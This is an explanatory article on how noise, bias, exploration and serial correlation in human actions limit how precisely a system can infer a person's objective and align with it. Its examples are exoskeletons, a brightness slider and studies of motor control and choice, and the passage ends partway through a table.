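# How Variability in Human Behavior Limits Alignment from Observed Actions

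## What does it mean to align a system with someone from their actions alone?

Alignment from observed actions is the problem of making a machine, or *system*, serve a person's objective when the only evidence of that objective is what the person does. The system must choose its own behavior to advance the objective, but it cannot observe it directly, ask about it or measure how far the person has achieved it. Versions of the problem arise in economics, cognitive science and the engineering of assistive devices.

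Some researchers consider learning from human behavior fundamental to safe artificial intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes that a machine's only aim should be to realize human preferences. The machine should start out uncertain about those preferences and treat human behavior as the ultimate source of information about them, since people cannot necessarily put their values into words. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), models value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. The human in this game may deliberately teach the robot, whereas in the simpler problem of learning from actions alone, the person is only doing the task and the system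 has to infer what it can from the record.

People who want the same thing on two different days do not act in exactly the same way on both, so a system that learns from their actions also has to learn from this variation.

### An exoskeleton and an assistant

*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) introduces the problem with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears and that adds force to a joint, for instance at the ankle with each step. The device adapts its assistance to reduce the energy the wearer spends on walking, but it cannot measure that energy directly. A laboratory can measure it from the gases the wearer breathes. According to *Predicting the metabolic cost of exoskeleton-assisted squatting using foot pressure features*, one estimate typically takes at least four to five minutes per setting of the device, the readings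 are noisy, and the wearer needs a mask that many find uncomfortable. This is impractical in everyday life, but the device can observe the wearer's movement all day.

A person's movements can help a system choose assistance that saves them energy. Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, used data from about 3,600 walking conditions in an earlier laboratory experiment to train a model. From the motion of the ankle and the settings of the device, the model predicted which of two patterns of assistance required less energy from the wearer. They then used the model to tune the exoskeleton during an hour of outdoor walking. The resulting assistance reduced the energy spent per distance by 17 ± 5 percent compared with normal shoes. This is close to alignment from actions, but the model depended on thousands of earlier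 energy measurements, and energy may not be what a given wearer cares about. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, note that the outcomes users value are often unknown and differ between people and contexts. Their method, which they tested on simulated users, asks the wearer to compare each new pattern of assistance with the previous one, which provides information that a passive observer would not have.

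Software assistants have the same gap and far more data. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the code editor Cursor uses records of which suggestions users accept or reject to train the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero, so a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance exceeds one in four. They also acknowledge that sometimes even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning could not tell what the user will do next. Learning from the pooled choices of many programmers is also different from finding out what one of them wants.

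Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) study alignment with a single user in *UPSHIFT*. They assume that satisfaction with a reply exists in the user's judgment, where no algorithm can observe it, and that each request for a revision is a noisy signal of it. A single request may reflect only a change of topic or a factual error. So they compare the language model's internal state before and after feedback, average the difference over the user's sessions, and add that average to the internal state when the model answers the user's next question. In a test with 40 simulated users and a language model as judge, every version they tried beat the unadjusted model. This supports the averaging, but it is still unclear how well it works for real people, whose inconsistencies the simulation may not reproduce.

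Sometimes the system should ask people what they want, but their answers can also be wrong. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people make 750 choices between pairs of imagined emails, picking the one they would rather have a drafting assistant for. Afterwards the participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but urgency had no correlation with their choices, while the effort of writing the email had a strong one. A rule based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7 percent of choices, and a rule based on behavior predicted 61.3 percent. The difference is small and neither rule predicted choices well, but the result is enough to show that asking people does not reliably reveal their objective.

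### Objective, best response and inverse problem

The *objective* here is a cost function, which assigns a number to what happens. The person tries to make that number as small as possible. (Much of the literature uses reward instead, which is cost with the sign reversed.) When the cost depends on what both the person and the system do, the person's *best response* is the action that minimizes the cost given what the system is doing.

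Isa, Ratliff and Burden use the cost ½h² + ½m², where h is the person's action and m is the system's, so the ideal is zero for both. Suppose the system holds m at 0.5. The person's best response is h = 0, as it would be for any other fixed m, so the action reveals nothing about what m should be. If the system instead follows the rule m = h + 0.5, the person faces the cost ½h² + ½(h + 0.5)², whose slope is 2h + 0.5, and the best response moves to h = −0.25 even though the objective hasn't changed. An action is therefore evidence about the objective and the system's behavior together, and how much it reveals about the objective depends partly on that behavior.

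The forward problem is to predict actions from an objective, and the *inverse problem* is to infer the objective from observed actions. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) draws the same distinction for models of human decisions, and adds that people often change their behavior in response to a system, based on their best guess about how it works. In machine learning, the inverse problem is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes it as famously underspecified, because many different objectives can account for the same behavior. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as evidence about the objective, modeling each as a choice that favors options with higher hidden reward (a model known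 as Boltzmann choice). More kinds of evidence narrow the set of candidate objectives, provided the system interprets each kind correctly.

However, a system does not always need to know the person's whole objective. To assist someone well, it may only need to find the point where the cost is lowest. Isa, Ratliff and Burden built their algorithm to do only that, and tested it on volunteers who tried to keep a circle on a screen small. Finding the lowest point is easier than recovering the whole objective, but it still depends on the point around which the person's actions vary.

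### A person with a slider

Suppose a person repeatedly sets a slider that runs from 0 to 100, such as the brightness control for a lamp in a room where nothing else changes. One position, theta, suits this person best. Each time, the person sets the slider to theta plus a random error. The errors are independent and have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. If theta is 60 and the errors follow a bell curve, about two in three settings fall between 50 and 70, and about one in 44 falls below 40. The system observes the settings but not theta, and must then set the slider itself.

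The scatter is *trial-to-trial variability*, the differences between one person's actions when the situation and the objective are the same. *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience* (Kille, Hagemann and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which people's paths, speeds and forces vary even as they try to repeat an identical task. It also separates variability that affects the goal from variability that does not. For example, a hand can drift sideways halfway to a target and still reach it, but the same drift at the target is a miss. On the slider, every departure from theta makes the result worse.

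A second person's theta may be 35, and the purpose of a personal system is to find such differences between people. Slade and colleagues' outdoor tuning gave each wearer roughly twice the benefit of a generic controller, and the settings that suited one wearer did not suit the next. A designer who pools everybody's data can easily mistake these differences for noise. If thetas vary across a population with a standard deviation of 20, the pooled settings have a standard deviation of about 22, and four-fifths of the variance comes from people preferring different slider positions.

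*Systematic error*, or bias, always shifts the settings in the same direction. Suppose the person sits at an angle to the scale and sets the slider 5 points too low every time. The settings now scatter around 55, and the record looks exactly like that of a person with a theta of 55 who reads the scale correctly. Averaging removes random error but not systematic error. The same problem arises with more complex behavior. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that when people may have false beliefs and cognitive biases, a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

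The unbiased version of the slider example thus assumes that people's actions are "noisily-optimal" with respect to fixed preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) identifies this as the fundamental assumption behind most learning of preferences from behavior. But people can err systematically, and their preferences can change.

### Two ways to score the result

Say the system places the slider at x. One score is the distance from the person's optimum, |x − theta|, in slider points. The other is the *excess cost*, the cost at x minus the lowest cost the person could have had. For a quadratic objective with curvature k, a number that expresses how steeply the cost climbs on either side of the optimum,

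excess cost = ½ · k · (x − theta)².

With k = 0.02, a miss of 10 points has an excess cost of 1 unit, a miss of 5 has 0.25 and a miss of 1 has 0.01. So a system that cuts its distance from 10 to 1 improves tenfold in distance and a hundredfold in excess cost. Distance matters when comparing the miss with the scatter in the person's actions, and excess cost matters when judging whether the person has any reason to mind the miss.

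Because the cost grows with the square of the error, a system's average excess cost is ½k(b² + s²), where b is the average error of its placements and s is their standard deviation. A system that copies the latest setting of an unbiased person has b = 0 and s = 10, so its average excess cost is 1 unit. If the person reads the scale 5 points low, the average rises to 1.25 units, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.25 from the bias.

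The quadratic form is a convenient approximation. Any smooth cost with some curvature at its minimum is roughly quadratic near that minimum, but *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* notes that squared-error models of movement, though often a good approximation, tend to penalize large errors too heavily. The excess-cost figures are therefore most reliable for small misses.

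Theorists who study long interactions add up the shortfall over time and call the sum *regret*. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines it, in its simplest form, as the reward the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight, minus the reward the human and assistant actually earned. As in the problem here, the paper's assistant sees the human's action but not the preference behind it. However, it also receives the reward after every round, which is a large advantage. For an exoskeleton, this would mean getting a reading of the wearer's effort after every adjustment.

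### What a "hard limit" could mean

The claim is that noise in a person's behavior limits how precisely a system can be aligned with them. Even if the person cannot hit theta to within 10 points in a single action, a system that learns from them might, because it can base its choice on many actions. Whether there is a limit, and how strict it is, depends on which of three things the claim means.

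Variability might limit alignment only by slowing it. The system's error would keep shrinking toward zero, but each improvement would take more observations. How much this matters depends on how much data the person supplies. Slade and colleagues could compare two patterns of assistance using 44 continuous steps, and people take thousands of steps a day. Someone who adjusts a lamp twice a week supplies about a hundred settings a year.

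It could also mean a floor that the designer can lower. The system that copies the latest setting never improves, however long it runs, because it responds in full to every new error. The fault lies in the rule, and a rule that responds less to each setting would do better. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, prove that a "helper" that observes only actions can converge on the optimum of a hidden objective, under certain assumptions about the objective's shape. The poster of the same title by Isa (2026) gives the version for a person whose behavior is noisy:

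average excess cost after k rounds ≤ ρᵏ · (excess cost at the start) + ε.

Here k counts rounds and is not the curvature. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks toward zero over the rounds, slowly if ρ is close to 1. The second term, ε, is the *noise floor*, the error that may remain after the system has stopped improving. Isa's table of design parameters shows that a helper that responds weakly to the person makes slow progress, while one that responds strongly amplifies the noise and raises the floor.

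In the strictest sense, a limit on alignment is an error that remains no matter how much behavioral data the system has. The person who reads the scale 5 points low is an example. After a million settings, the system can place the slider at 55 with great confidence, but the result is still 0.25 units worse than the best setting each time. A single fact about how the person misreads the scale would help.

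Random noise can also produce this kind of error if the system handles it badly. Suppose theta is 97 and the slider stops at 100. The limit cuts short upward errors but not downward ones, so the settings average about 94.3, no matter how many the system collects. A system that uses this average has a permanent error of nearly 3 points. It could eliminate that error in the long run by using the median, which is still 97.

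## How much does one person's behavior vary, and why?

A standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point slider is close to the scatter of some ordinary arm movements. *Motor Learning Is Optimally Tuned to the Properties of Motor Noise* (van Beers, 2009) describes an experiment in which eight people moved a fingertip 10 centimeters to a visible target. They could not see their hand while it moved, but afterwards they saw where it had landed and received a score for accuracy. Each person made 24 series of 30 movements, with one target per series. The first movement of a series was often more than 2 centimeters off, and most of that error disappeared within a few attempts, but some remained. In the model that van Beers fitted to the data, the typical distance between a landing point and the average landing point settles at 9 to 10 millimeters, nearly a tenth of the length of the movement.

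### Where errors of movement come from

Sensory noise is error in the brain's estimate of where things are or how they move. Planning noise arises when the brain generates a command for the muscles, and execution noise arises when motor neurons relay the command and muscles turn it into force. An observer sees only the resulting movement, which combines all three kinds of noise.

The order of the errors helps separate planning from execution. According to van Beers, the brain prepares each movement by adjusting the plan for the previous one, so random errors in planning carry over into later movements, while random errors in execution affect only one. The larger the share of noise that comes from planning, the more similar consecutive landing points should be. Van Beers fitted a model to this similarity and to how quickly large initial errors shrank, and attributed about 21 percent of the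 variance from motor noise to planning and 79 percent to execution. A rival model, in which the brain starts each correction from a noise-free aim, could not reproduce both features at once.

If the slider's variance of 100 divided in the same way, planning would contribute 21 (a standard deviation of 4.6 points) and execution 79 (a standard deviation of 8.9 points). Perfect planning would reduce the overall standard deviation only from 10 to 8.9.

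In an earlier study of reaching, *The role of execution noise in movement variability*, van Beers, Haggard and Wolpert (2004) also attributed variability to execution, though their conclusion that it accounts for "at least a large proportion" is a weaker claim than 79 percent. Noise in the strength and duration of the motor commands could explain the pattern of errors, but planning noise could not.

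Other evidence gives planning a larger role. Churchland and colleagues recorded neurons in the cortex while reaches were being prepared. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* summarizes their result as attributing at least 30 percent of behavioral variability to planning, while *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance* gives the figure as half of the variability in the reaches' speed profiles. Neither figure is directly comparable with van Beers's 21 percent, which concerns where the finger lands, and reaches that vary in speed can still end in the same place.

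The type of movement matters too. In *Interacting noise sources shape patterns of arm movement variability in three-dimensional space*, people approached each target from two directions. Their landing points varied mostly in depth (toward and away from the person), and the scatter did not generally line up with the direction of movement. Visual planning errors should be largest in depth, so the study concluded that planning noise dominates the pattern.

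Eye movements provide the strongest case for a sensory source of variation in behavior. When an object starts to move, the eye accelerates to follow it, and for about the first 125 milliseconds the movement depends only on what the eye saw before it began moving. *A sensory source for motor variation* (Osborne, Lisberger and Bialek, 2005) analyzed how this response varied between repetitions, and *Searching for simplicity* (Stephens, Osborne and Bialek, 2010) explains the reasoning. With horizontal and vertical velocity sampled every millisecond, each response is a list of 250 numbers, which could vary in many ways. When monkeys held their gaze on a point, the small fluctuations in their eye movements had about 80 significant patterns. After the researchers subtracted these background fluctuations, three patterns accounted for about 94 percent of the variation in how the monkeys began to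 follow a target.

The three patterns were what we would expect if the eye accurately followed a target whose direction, speed or starting time the brain had slightly misjudged. The size of these inferred errors also matched the limits of perception in tests where the only task is to tell one motion from another. There is no particular reason to expect noise in the muscles to produce either match.

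The result does not extend to all eye movements. Van Beers (2007) concluded in *The sources of variability in saccadic eye movements* that sensory uncertainty, planning and execution all contribute to variability in saccades, the quick jumps of the eye from one point to another. *Shared Mechanisms Drive Ocular Following and Motion Perception* found that people's eye movements and their judgments of motion varied together from trial to trial in the later part of tracking, although the eye movements varied more. It proposes that a shared sensory source causes both to vary, with further noise added separately to the eye movements and the judgments.

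The source of variability affects which errors end up in the data of a system that learns from actions. Someone who moves the brightness slider too far can see the mistake and move it back, so with enough time most execution noise should disappear before the system records a setting. But someone who cannot tell a brightness of 55 from one of 60 will not notice an error of that size, so it can remain in the recorded setting. Exoskeleton wearers cannot correct execution errors in the same way, because a step is over before they can revise it.

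### Speed, force and Fitts's law

The scatter of a movement also depends on how the person makes it. Strong commands to the muscles are noisier than weak ones. This *signal-dependent noise* arises because the standard deviation of a motor neuron's firing grows with its average rate, and is typically 10 to 25 percent of that rate. At 10 percent, doubling a command's strength from 100 to 200 units raises its standard deviation from 10 to 20.

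Noise in motor commands is signal-dependent, meaning that stronger commands bring more noise. Fast movements need strong commands, so they leave the hand further from the target on average. If noise had the same size whatever the command, the fastest possible movement would be the most accurate, because errors would have the least time to build up. According to the minimum-variance theory (1998), the brain chooses the sequence of commands that makes the final position least variable for a given duration. The theory reproduces the smooth rise and fall in speed of natural arm and eye movements without assuming, as earlier theories did, that the brain values smoothness for its own sake.

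It also reproduces *Fitts's law*, the best-known rule relating speed to accuracy:

T = a + b · log₂(2A/W).

T is the time a movement takes, A is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the task. For a target 2 centimeters wide at a distance of 16 centimeters, 2A/W is 16 and its base-2 logarithm is 4. Halving the width or doubling the distance raises the logarithm to 5, so the movement takes longer by b. If b is 0.1 seconds, a person who wants to save a tenth of a second has to accept a target twice as wide.

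*High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* argues that variable planning causes part of the tradeoff, while accepting that signal-dependent noise exists and may also contribute. If execution noise alone were responsible, planning should vary equally for large and small targets. Recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys were instead consistent with planning variability that differs with target size.

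On either account, the amount of noise in one person's behavior varies. The standard deviation of their slider settings might be 10 points for a quick flick from the far end of the scale and much less for a slow adjustment.

### Choices that change when the question does not

People also vary when the action requires no physical skill. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994), 80 people made 100 choices between two lotteries, then made the same 100 choices again on another day. About a quarter of their answers changed. *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* (Camerer, 1989) found that almost a third of people reversed their answer to a repeated question.

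If a person's choices are independent, a reversal rate of 25 percent means that they depart from their usual preference in about one in seven choices, rather than one in four. Someone who picks their usual option with probability p will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 25 percent when p is about 0.85. Even someone who is completely indifferent, with p at one half, would reverse only half the time.

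The reversal rate also depends on how close the options are. Suppose the person whose theta is 60 must choose between a slider fixed at 50 and one fixed at 90. Their sense of the best position varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 10. They pick 50 whenever that sense falls below the midpoint, 70, which happens 84 percent of the time, so two successive answers differ 27 percent of the time. If the options are 50 and 72, the midpoint moves to 61 and the reversal rate rises to nearly 50 percent, even though the person's sense of the best position varies no more than before. Because the reversal rate depends on the questions as much as on the person, a rate measured in lottery experiments cannot be assumed to hold for lamps or exoskeletons.

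Much of this variability seems to arise while people are working out the answer. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, had people watch sequences of tilted patterns and judge which of two categories each sequence came from. No single pattern was conclusive, so people had to combine the evidence. They could go wrong by misperceiving a pattern, combining the patterns badly or giving an answer they did not intend. Combining the patterns badly caused most of the avoidable errors. About two-thirds of the errors from this source were due to noise, in the terms of the slider example, because the same evidence led to different conclusions on different occasions. The rest were due to systematic error, meaning consistent departures from the best rule.

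Some people vary their choices on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) had participants choose between lotteries, asked some of the questions three times in a row, and told participants in advance about the repetition. Forgetting or a change of taste could therefore hardly explain different answers. Yet 71 percent of participants changed their answer on at least one of the hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Some were also willing to pay a small amount to have a coin flip decide. Few did so when one option was clearly better.

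A system that treats all variation as error will misinterpret deliberate randomization. If a person chooses one kind of music seven times in ten because they like a mixture, a system that always plays that kind removes the variety they wanted. Their record of choices could look the same as that of a person who always wants that kind but makes a mistake three times in ten.

### Variation that is not noise

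Some variation has a cause that an observer could in principle identify. For example, people try different actions when they do not yet know which is best. *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* (Chen, Mohr and Galea, 2017) describes a main task in which 24 people had to find invisible curved paths by sliding a finger across a desk. After each attempt they saw only a score, which rose to a maximum of 50 as they got closer to the path. They had 25 attempts at each of 24 paths. In a separate test, the same people traced visible curves, which measured how much their movements varied when they knew exactly what to do.

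Early in each search, movements varied far more than in the tracing test. The variation then fell toward the level of motor noise but remained somewhat higher. People also made larger changes after low scores than after high ones, which purely random error would not produce. In a version with the same structure but no motor noise, people clicked on a grid to find a hidden cell, and their average score reached 49.98, compared with only about 41 in the reaching version. In these tasks, at least, people's choices became almost perfectly precise once they had a clear score to learn from, but their movements remained less precise.

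Exploration also affects what a person's behavior seems to show about their preferences. Four of the 24 participants made nearly straight movements throughout and so never found out what a curve would earn. An observer could easily take their consistency for a firm preference for straight paths. A system that learned only from the first few attempts of the other 20 would have the opposite problem, because much of its data would be guesses that the person later abandoned. *Modeling inter-trial variability of pointing movements during visuomotor adaptation* notes that variability also increases early in learning a new motor skill.

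People also vary because they correct themselves. In a second experiment, van Beers secretly moved the displayed landing point halfway toward the target, so that people saw only half of each error. Successive landing points became more alike, as they would if people were now correcting too little. If people had been ignoring small errors, the change should have made no difference once they had settled down. They had evidently been adjusting after every movement, by over a third of the error when the display was accurate. Some of those adjustments responded to chance errors in carrying out the movement, which would not have recurred, so a correction can move the hand away from a good aim.

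Knelange and López-Moliner (2020), in *Increased error-correction leads to both higher levels of variability and adaptation*, found that error correction can account for differences in variability between people. Their 17 participants tried to intercept a moving target with a hand-controlled cursor. After 80 attempts, the experimenters delayed the cursor by a tenth of a second. Participants whose speed had varied more before the delay adapted to it better, with a correlation of 0.51. They may have explored more, but the more variable half of the group also tended to speed up after arriving late and slow down after arriving early. Someone in that half who had been a tenth of a second late moved about 1.6 centimeters per second faster on the next attempt. The other half showed no such reliable pattern.

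The half of the participants whose speed varied more did not differ from the other half in how much their timing errors varied. So they were not worse at the task, and a system that took their variable speed as a sign of carelessness would have misjudged them. Knelange and López-Moliner call their results inconclusive. The sample was small, and the correlation across individuals appeared two and three attempts after an error but not on the next attempt.

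A person's behavior can also vary because they apply the same wrong rule every time. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) argues that this may be the main source of behavioral variability in complex tasks. Suppose the person at the slider has two impressions of the right position, one from looking at the lamp and one from memory. Both are correct on average, but the first has a standard deviation of 4 points and the second of 20. The best rule puts 96 percent of the weight on the first impression, which gives a standard deviation of 3.9. If the person weights the two equally, the standard deviation is 10.2.

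This person adds no randomness when combining the impressions, but the poor rule lets through variation that a better rule would have suppressed. A system that sees only the settings can't distinguish this from a shaky hand. The remedies differ, however, because a person could learn to trust the look of the lamp, while no instruction would make a motor neuron fire more regularly.

### How long an error lasts

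The slider example assumes that each error is independent of the last. This was nearly true in van Beers's experiment, where the correlation between successive landing points was near zero across the last 25 movements of each series, even though the plan kept shifting. Planning errors that carry over make successive movements more alike and corrections make them less alike, but at the rate people correct, the two effects roughly cancel.

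When people have no reason to correct a deviation, it can carry over into their next movements. Van Beers, Brenner and Smeets (2013), in *Random walk of motor planning in task-irrelevant dimensions*, asked six people to make 200 movements to each of several lines. The score depended only on how far from the line they landed, not on where along it. For a representative participant aiming at a line that pointed directly away from the starting position, the correlation between successive landing points was 0.02 across the line and 0.81 along it. On a diagonal line, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.83. On an arc, where movement along the target meant a change of direction rather than distance, the correlation along the target was only 0.12.

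The explanation is that planning errors accumulate when nothing opposes them, so the aim wanders as a *random walk*, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. The same study found positive correlations in other features that did not affect success, such as how much of a large gaze shift came from the head rather than the eyes. According to *Posture dependent factors influence movement variability when reaching to nearby virtual objects*, the wandering may help by exposing people to commands they would not otherwise have tried.

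A system may record a feature of someone's behavior without any data showing that the person is indifferent to it. It could then infer a stable preference from long stretches of similar actions, and a change of mind from the gradual shift that follows.

Stride times in walking are correlated over much longer stretches. *Fractal dynamics of human gait* (Hausdorff, Purdon and colleagues, 1996) timed each stride as healthy people walked for an hour at slow, usual and fast paces. At all three paces, the fluctuations remained correlated for up to a thousand strides. The long correlations disappeared when people walked in time with a metronome.

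The correlations between strides decayed as a power law, which is much slower than exponential decay. If a correlation of 0.8 between neighboring strides shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each further stride, it is 0.11 at a distance of ten strides and practically zero at a hundred. If it instead falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the distance, it is 0.25 at ten strides and 0.08 at a hundred. An exoskeleton can record a thousand strides in under half an hour, but if they are correlated this way, their average is less precise than that of a thousand independent strides.

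The table shows what the evidence supports for each source of variation. The sizes come from different tasks and measures, so they cannot be added together.

| Source of variation | Typical size | Independent between trials? | Does practice reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory noise | About 94% of the variation when monkeys' eyes begin to follow a target, after subtracting background noise (Stephens and colleagues) | Often assumed, rarely measured | Unclear |
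| Planning noise | 21% of motor noise in reaching (van Beers); 30–50% of variability in summaries of the brain recordings | No; it accumulates unless the person corrects it | Not entirely; it persists in familiar movements |
| Execution noise | 79% of motor noise in reaching (van Beers) | Yes, in the standard models | Not entirely; slower movements reduce it |
| Noisy inference | About two-thirds of the loss from combining evidence badly (Drugowitsch and colleagues) | Unclear | Unclear |
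| Choice reversals from all causes | About 25% of repeated lottery choices (Hey and Orme) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Deliberate randomization | 71% of people changed at least one hard answer (Agranov and Ortoleva) | Not necessarily; people may alternate | No reason to expect it, since the person intends it |
| Exploration | Well above motor noise at first (Chen and colleagues) | No; it depends on the last result | Yes, within 25 attempts |
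| Correction of the last error | Over a third of each error in reaching (van Beers) | No; it depends on the last error | Large corrections soon end, small ones continue |
| Consistent use of a wrong rule | From 3.9 to 10.2 points in the slider example | Depends on the information the person receives | Yes, if the person learns a better rule |
| Slow fluctuation in walking | Correlated for up to 1,000 strides (Hausdorff and colleagues) | No | Not entirely; it persists in healthy adults |

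## How precisely can an objective be estimated from noisy actions?

Estimation is easiest when the system only watches, the person's objective stays fixed, nothing the system does affects their behavior, and its noise model correctly describes how their actions scatter around theta. On the slider, the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, σ, of 10 points.

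The natural estimate of theta is the average of the settings. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of n settings has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of that is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the average and theta:

standard error = σ / √n.

If individual settings have a standard deviation of σ = 10 points, the standard error of their average is 2 points after 25 settings and 1 point after 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many settings. If the system places the slider at the average of n settings, the expected excess loss is ½kσ²/n. With k = 0.02, this is 1/n units, or 0.04 after 25 settings and 0.01 after 100.

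An experiment with ankle exoskeletons closely resembled the slider example. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) had 24 people repeatedly choose the assistance they liked best while walking. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) reports that they chose by touching points on a blank grid. One axis changed the strength of the assistance and the other its timing, but nobody told the participants what the axes did. One person's choices typically varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 newton-meters in strength and 1.5 percent of the gait cycle in timing. If those errors were independent and centered on what the person wanted, averaging 12 trials would estimate the preferred strength with a standard error of about 0.5 newton-meters.

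Preferred strengths ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-meters across the group, so even a single choice was quite informative about how wearers differed. Preferred timings covered only about 5 percent of the gait cycle, so a single choice of timing was less informative. The inexperienced wearers came to prefer stronger assistance as the experiment went on, so some of the scatter may reflect a changing preference, which the formula does not account for.

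### The best that any method can do

Another method might estimate theta more precisely from the same settings than the average does. For each candidate value of theta, a system can calculate the *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed settings would be if that value were correct. The logarithm of the likelihood, plotted against the candidate values, forms a hill with its peak at the average. *Fisher information* is the expected curvature of that hill, so the peak is sharper when Fisher information is higher. When it is low, as *Generation, Annihilation and Flow of Structural Information in Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (2026) explains, the peak is broad and many nearby values are almost as likely.

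If 25 settings average 60, they are about one-seventh as probable when theta is 64 as when it is 60. With 100 settings and the same average, that fraction falls to about 1/3,000.

For a single setting, the log-likelihood is −(setting − theta)²/2σ² plus a constant. This is a parabola with a curvature of 1/σ², so each setting contributes 0.01 units of information. Information from independent observations adds up, so n settings contribute n/σ² units. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses this property to study how much an agent's behavior reveals to an observer.

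An unbiased estimator gives the right answer on average, whatever theta is. By the *Cramér-Rao bound*, its variance cannot be smaller than one divided by the Fisher information. *Real-time optimal quantum control for atomic magnetometers with decoherence* (2025) explains that no data processing, however clever, can get around this limit. On the slider, the bound is σ²/n, which is exactly the variance of the average, so no unbiased method can be more precise than averaging.

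A biased method can sometimes get its error below the bound. A system that ignores the data and always answers 60 has no error for a person whose theta is 60. *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that pushing the error below the bound for some values raises it for others, and compares this to a waterbed. In one example, the task is to estimate a number between −1 and 1 from one observation with a noise variance of 0.5. The expected squared error, added up over the whole range, is 1.0 for an estimate that repeats the observation and 0.667 for one that always answers zero. A Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every value in the range as equally plausible lowers it to 0.392, and no method can get below 0.372.

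The same thing happens if the slider system uses information about other people. Suppose thetas in the population average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. After one setting, the best compromise gives 80 percent of the weight to the setting and 20 percent to the population average. This reduces the mean squared error across the population from 100 to 80. The error falls for people whose theta is within 30 points of 50 and rises for those further out. It is 68 for a theta of 60, but 128 for a theta of 90 (ignoring the end of the scale). After 25 settings, the error across the population is 3.96, compared with 4 for the plain average of the settings, so information about other people helps mainly at the start.

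Averaging can also work for more complex objectives. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) describes a method that first estimates averages from noisy recordings of behavior, then uses them to estimate the parameters of the cost function. The method is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the right values as the data grow. But the distribution of the noise, or at least certain averages of it, must be known.

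### When errors resemble one another

Errors in real behavior often persist from one action to the next. Suppose the correlation between neighboring settings is 0.8 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, to 0.64, 0.51 and so on. A setting's correlations with all later settings add up to 4, as do its correlations with all earlier ones. In a long record, the variance of the average is therefore 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

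A hundred such settings give only about as much information as 11 independent ones. *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean* (Zwiers and von Storch, 1993) calls this number the equivalent sample size. The standard error is therefore about 3 points instead of 1, and the system needs about 900 settings to reduce it to 1. Even if the system knows the correlation exactly and weights the settings optimally, the error is still 2.9 points.

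Ignoring the correlation barely changes the estimate, but it makes the system far too confident. The system would calculate a standard error of 1 point, and its 95 percent range, about 2 points on either side of the average, would contain theta only about half the time. Kirchner warns in a teaching note on serial correlation that tests for trends have a similar problem. With a correlation of about 0.5, a test that should find a nonexistent trend 5 percent of the time finds one roughly 30 percent of the time. A system that used such a test on a person's settings would often report a change of mind that had not happened.

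Correlation between errors can also make the estimate more precise. If someone overcorrects, a setting that is too low tends to follow one that is too high, and the errors partly cancel. With a correlation of −0.3 between neighboring settings, the average of 100 settings is about as precise as the average of 186 independent ones. Averaging may also work best for the features of behavior that people care about. In the reaching experiments by van Beers and colleagues, people's corrections kept errors in those features nearly uncorrelated.

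Some correlations between errors fade so slowly that the square-root rule fails. The *Hurst exponent*, H, describes how fast the spread of a running total of errors grows with their number. As *On the relationship between the Hurst exponent* (2015) explains, the spread grows as the square root of that number when the errors are independent, which corresponds to H = 0.5. If errors reinforce each other over long stretches, the total spreads faster and H is higher. The squared error of the average of n errors then shrinks as n to the power 2H − 2, a rate that *How the instability of ranks under long memory affects large-sample inference* (2016) uses. For H = 0.75, the standard error is σ divided by the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

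| Number of settings | Standard error, independent errors | Standard error, correlation of 0.8 between neighbors | Standard error, H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 points | 5.4 points | 4.5 points |
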